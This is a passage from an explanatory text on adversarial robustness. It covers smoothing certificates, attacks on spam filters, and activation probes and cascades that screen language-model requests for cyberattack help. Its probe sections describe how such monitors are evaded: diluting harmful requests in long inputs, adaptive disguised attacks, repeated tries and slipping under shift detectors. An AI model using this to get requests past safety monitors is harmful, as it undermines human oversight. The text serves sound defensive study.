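Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the guessed label, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

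### Certified results

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy for ImageNet.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

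Larger radii need more noise, and more noise hides more of the picture. Certificates therefore come with their own cost in accuracy.

More recent work has made certification faster by reducing the sampling it requires, which can be extensive. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, for example, used 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast.

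*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tests networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The best one had a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 75.28% robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison, because the two tests allow changes of very different sizes. The certificate covers changes with a total length of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Bunzel's comparison lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8/255, so the total length can reach 1.74, about 55 times as much.

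A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and a test with real attacks gives an upper limit. The two can be far apart. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested smoothed detectors of network attacks. Adversarial examples made for a different model failed on 91.4% to 100% of the inputs that the detectors had classified correctly, but certified accuracy was only 59.4% to 81.7%. Part of the difference arises because certified accuracy counts all inputs, including those the detectors got wrong or declined to classify. The attack was also weak because it did not target the smoothed detectors.

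### What a guarantee in one norm leaves open

Noise that follows a bell curve certifies a classifier only against changes of limited Euclidean length. A radius of 0.5 covers an ImageNet photograph in which every value changes by at most 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one brightness step. Covering the 4 steps per value in Bunzel's comparison would take a radius of about 6.1. A radius of 0.5 also doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, a change of length √3, or about 1.73. Adding stickers or recolouring a picture usually makes a change much longer than 0.5 too.

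Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes. Uniform noise, for example, can certify a prediction against all changes whose absolute values add up to less than a given limit. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists an earlier result of this kind, with 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a total change of 0.5. Without noisy images in training, the figure was 10.2%, about what guessing would give.

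A different method certifies predictions against changes of up to ε in each input value by tracking how far every unit's output could move. The most a first-layer unit's score can move is exactly ε times the sum of its absolute weights. In later layers, the calculation assumes that all the earlier outputs can be at their worst together. A single input usually cannot cause this, so the resulting limits are safe but often wider than necessary. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a version called CROWN-IBP, which certifies an image only if the correct class is sure to outscore every other.

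A certificate of this kind shows that the classifier's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that the answer is right. A classifier can therefore have a certified wrong label for an ordinary photograph, or a certified label of "frog" for random noise. Certificates also do not address the opposite failure, in which a classifier keeps its label after an attacker has destroyed the object in the picture.

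### Testing by attackers who know the defence

Many defences have seemed to work only because they were tested against weak attacks. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies from 2017 and 2018 in which stronger attacks broke defences that had no proof of robustness. Such defences often seem to work because they hide the gradient without removing the errors.

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to a linear classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. If the pixel values are evenly spread, this pushes about a tenth of them over a rounding threshold, and rounding then changes each of those by 0.1. On average, the score moves as far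 as it would without the rounding.

Wang's full defence has a similar problem. It combines distances with the original classifier's predictions, and small changes to the input can make its internal state jump. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would make the defence look stronger than it is, and therefore also attacks several smoother substitutes, including the original classifier, and tests the resulting inputs on the defended network. The defence still improved several of the best adversarially trained models. But Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and attacks on substitutes can miss the worst change, so the measured robustness is only an upper limit on the true robustness.

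Detectors need the same kind of test, since Borji could adapt the attack to evade the one detector that had caught it.

A proof removes the need to guess which attacks will come, but only for the outcome it covers. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to make a smoothed classifier abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, because the classifier then labels barely more than half of the noisy copies correctly. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but doesn't provide a useful one, so the system around the classifier still has to handle the input.

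## Weighted-threshold classifiers as filters and safety monitors

Engineers now use large networks to recognise photographs, but they still use single weighted thresholds where each decision must take little computation. Such classifiers were common as spam filters in the early 2000s, and AI companies have more recently begun using them to detect harmful requests to language models. In both uses, some people try to fool the classifier, and the inputs also change for reasons unrelated to those attempts.

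### A game between filter and sender

A naive Bayes spam filter weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email. If a word appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, its weight is the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. If the percentages were swapped, its weight would be about −2.1. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

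*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which both sides face penalties. In one version, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. If a message is spam with probability p, blocking it earns p − 10(1 − p) points on average, and delivering it earns (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better only if p is above about 85%. If the filter loses 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, p has to be above 99.8%.

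The sender gains 20 points when a spam message gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words always results in a net loss. The sender's best plan is to add the words with the most negative weights first and stop as soon as the total falls below the threshold. If 20 words are not enough, the sender leaves the message alone.

Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that accounts for this plan. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages that a sender would have turned into it and adds their probabilities to the probability of spam. This mainly affects messages that score just below the threshold and would score above it without one of their innocent words, because a sender trying to add as few words as possible stops once the message falls below the threshold.

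They tested both filters on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received.

| Filter | What the sender does | Spam let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the sender | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the sender | Swaps words for synonyms | 164 | 1 |

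The second filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It was designed on the assumption that senders disguise their spam, so it treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as more likely to be legitimate.

The experiment gives the sender perfect knowledge of the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call unrealistic. The filter also needs information about the sender's costs and methods. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that senders add start to appear often in spam, so their weights rise and senders drop them. The words then become rare in spam again, their weights fall, and senders go back to them.

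### How innocent words offset incriminating ones

Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0.5. A message contains "cheap", "pills" and "order", with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so it scores 1.5. The sender adds ten words typical of legitimate email, each with a weight of −0.11. The score falls to 0.4 and the message gets through, although it still contains all three original words. The message is an adversarial example whose budget is the number of words added. It is also a human-detectable failure, because the reader can immediately see that it is an advertisement.

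In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many good words a sender who doesn't know the weights needs to get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

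| How the sender finds the words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with known spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Testing words and keeping the first that help | 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Testing words and searching for the strongest | 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made the messages look more like spam to the filters. Spammers had already been adding random words, so the filters had learned to treat many of them as signs of spam.

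The logistic regression filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a sender who could test messages needed fewer words to defeat it. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single well-chosen word could offset much more. Retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

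Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Before retraining, adding the strongest words cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After retraining on 5,000 more messages that included altered spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. A filter that looks for lists of unrelated words would miss innocent words worked into ordinary sentences, and occasional random answers would not stop a sender who repeats each test and averages the results.

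That test used the same word lists for retraining and for the new attack, so it shows that retraining protects against a known list. To protect against new lists, the filter's owner has to retrain faster than senders can find new words. Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter by sending messages that end up in the training data. Nelson found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable.

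### Reading a language model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, so it can use what the model has computed about a request as well as the request's words.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest of these probes averages the activations x₁ to xₙ of a request's n tokens at one layer and computes

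score = w·(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n + b.

The probe converts the score into a probability, as logistic regression does, and flags the request if the probability exceeds a threshold τ. This is the same as flagging scores above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 when τ is 0.9. The probe is therefore a single weighted-threshold classifier whose input is the average activation. Developers train it with logistic loss on human-labelled requests.

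A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the language model has to compute anyway. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each token may have 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, so the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The model needs roughly one per parameter, or about 2 million times as many. Monitoring every request with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of the service.

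### Consulting a larger model when the probe is unsure

A language model can also act as a classifier if it receives the request along with instructions for judging it. Kramár and colleagues combine a weighted-threshold classifier with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds.

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, let the request through.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, flag it.
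3. If the score is in between, ask the language model and use its answer.

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are large and overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

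"Error" here is a weighted average of several error rates. Because attacks are rare, a false alarm on unrelated traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a classifier can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. Flash had a weighted error of only 2.04% but missed 8.58% of short attacks and 13.51% of attacks spread over several turns. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their tests missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of unrelated requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then out of a million requests this probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests.

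A cascade also cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If an attack scores below the lower threshold, the language model never receives it. Lowering that threshold reduces this risk but sends more harmless requests to the language model, which takes more compute to run.

### Long inputs and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and then tested them on other kinds of input, including inputs with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, some with a harmful request inserted.

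| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Chosen probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
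| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the harmful part. Suppose each token of a harmful request contributes +10 and each token of ordinary code contributes −1. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens averages 10 by itself. Among 899,000 tokens of code, the average is (10,000 − 899,000)/900,000, or about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

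The second probe keeps a running average of recent tokens and uses its highest value, so harmless text elsewhere cannot hide a harmful passage. But in a long harmless input, the running average has many chances to rise above the threshold by accident. This probe therefore caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

The chosen probe passes each token's activations through a small network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest. It still ends by comparing one score with a threshold, but the earlier steps make it more than a single weighted threshold. Another probe, trained directly on long inputs, missed only 1.34% of long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train. No method was best on every kind of input.

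### Requests that only sound harmful

A probe may partly detect alarming words, as a spam filter does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four language models with 450 prompts, chosen so that words alone would be a poor guide to whether a prompt is safe. The safe prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?", and the unsafe ones use the same vocabulary. For comparison, Tsatsos trained logistic regression on the text alone, which amounts to a small spam filter.

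The results are given as AUC, the share of all pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt in which the unsafe prompt has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier to 0.64. Part of the probes' advantage was therefore specific to the first collection. Tsatsos cites a more negative result from a 2026 study by Cheng Wang and colleagues, in which simple word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of data.

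At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. A person reading one of these prompts could often see that it was harmless. The exact rate depends on OR-Bench's labels, which came from automatic moderation.

The thresholds did not transfer between collections either. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores. If the scores in both collections follow bell curves with the same spread, the average score for harmful prompts fell by about two standard deviations. The AUC can stay the same despite such a drop, because it depends only on how the scores rank within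 one collection. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but a fixed threshold catches fewer harmful prompts.

### When the model underneath changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, but developers often replace their models. Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on versions of that model that have been trained further. The further training rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Changes at right angles to a probe's weight vector don't affect its output, and the AUC on the first collection changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The default threshold transferred less well, and on successors trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

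A probe's weights don't carry over between separately trained models, because the same position in the list of activations can stand for something different in each model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each input through the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, which makes the probe's inputs comparable across models. Probes moved to a new model this way kept at least 85% of their performance above chance on average, but some transferred poorly. On one set of trivia questions, the AUC for predicting the correct answer fell from 0.89 to 0.73, even though a probe trained on the new model could still predict it well.

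### Rounding differences

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the computer processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or legitimate. To test whether the differences in activations affect probes, Khatri then changed the number of requests processed together and the precision of the arithmetic.

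Only 0.076% of decisions changed when the probes took their input from the end of the prompt. At the highest precision, changing the number of requests processed together changed no decisions in 201,960 comparisons. At a common lower precision, the same change moved the activations by about 1% of their length. If this movement has a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, its component along the probe's weight vector is about 1/64 of its size. Rounding therefore reverses a decision only when the score was already very close to the threshold.

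The differences were larger when the model was writing text. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and all the text after that word may then differ. At the lower precision, two runs had diverged by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' decisions changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where it had not. Khatri also points out that much of this is hard to see in the accuracy figures, because decisions that change from right to wrong are largely offset by others that change from wrong to right.

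### Noticing that the inputs have changed

A deployed classifier's accuracy can fall unnoticed because nobody immediately supplies the right answers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only the classifier's scores. The monitor compares the 100 or 200 most recent scores with a stored set from normal use. For every cut-off, it computes the share of scores below the cut-off in each set, and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares is too big. If 90% of normal scores are below 0.5 but only 55% of recent ones are, the difference at that cut-off is 0.35.

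In 800 tests with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes without raising an alarm on a matching, unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

The changes were also easier to detect than many real ones. Most of the new inputs were harmful prompts that replaced harmless ones, so the mixture of classes changed as well as the wording. The result shows only that the monitor can detect a change in scores. It would miss an increase in a classifier's mistakes if the overall distribution of scores stayed the same.

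### Accidental and deliberate failure

Long inputs, new wording and rounding differences can cause accidental errors. Developers can estimate how often these errors occur by testing the classifier on inputs like those it receives in use, and can often reduce them with more varied training data or a different threshold.

A measured error rate is a much weaker guide when someone is trying to cause the error. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests. If a person can try 100 different versions and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Someone who learns from each answer may need fewer attempts. Monitoring the distribution of scores is little help, because one disguised request in a window of 100 changes the share of scores in any range by at most one percentage point. Dalvi and colleagues made a similar point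 about methods that adapt to gradual changes in data, which allow the inputs to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. On a test set of automatically disguised attacks, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers cite other work arguing that preventing adaptive attacks is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Google DeepMind has nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini, and the team presents them as a supplement to other safeguards, including measures that apply to users rather than single requests.

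### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act treats accidental and deliberate failure separately (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. It names adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and also covers tampering with training data. Providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks "where appropriate".

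The article does not set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but this rule does not mention accuracy under attack. Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the law.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 of Article 15 with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with images from a new X-ray machine, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. They also note a conflict with an older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity includes accidental causes. A certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements,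 so it is unclear which definition applies.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk to people in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. An ordinary spam filter fits neither description. A probe that monitors a general-purpose language model does not fall under Article 15 just because it is used for safety. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under Article 55.

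The requirements of Article 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
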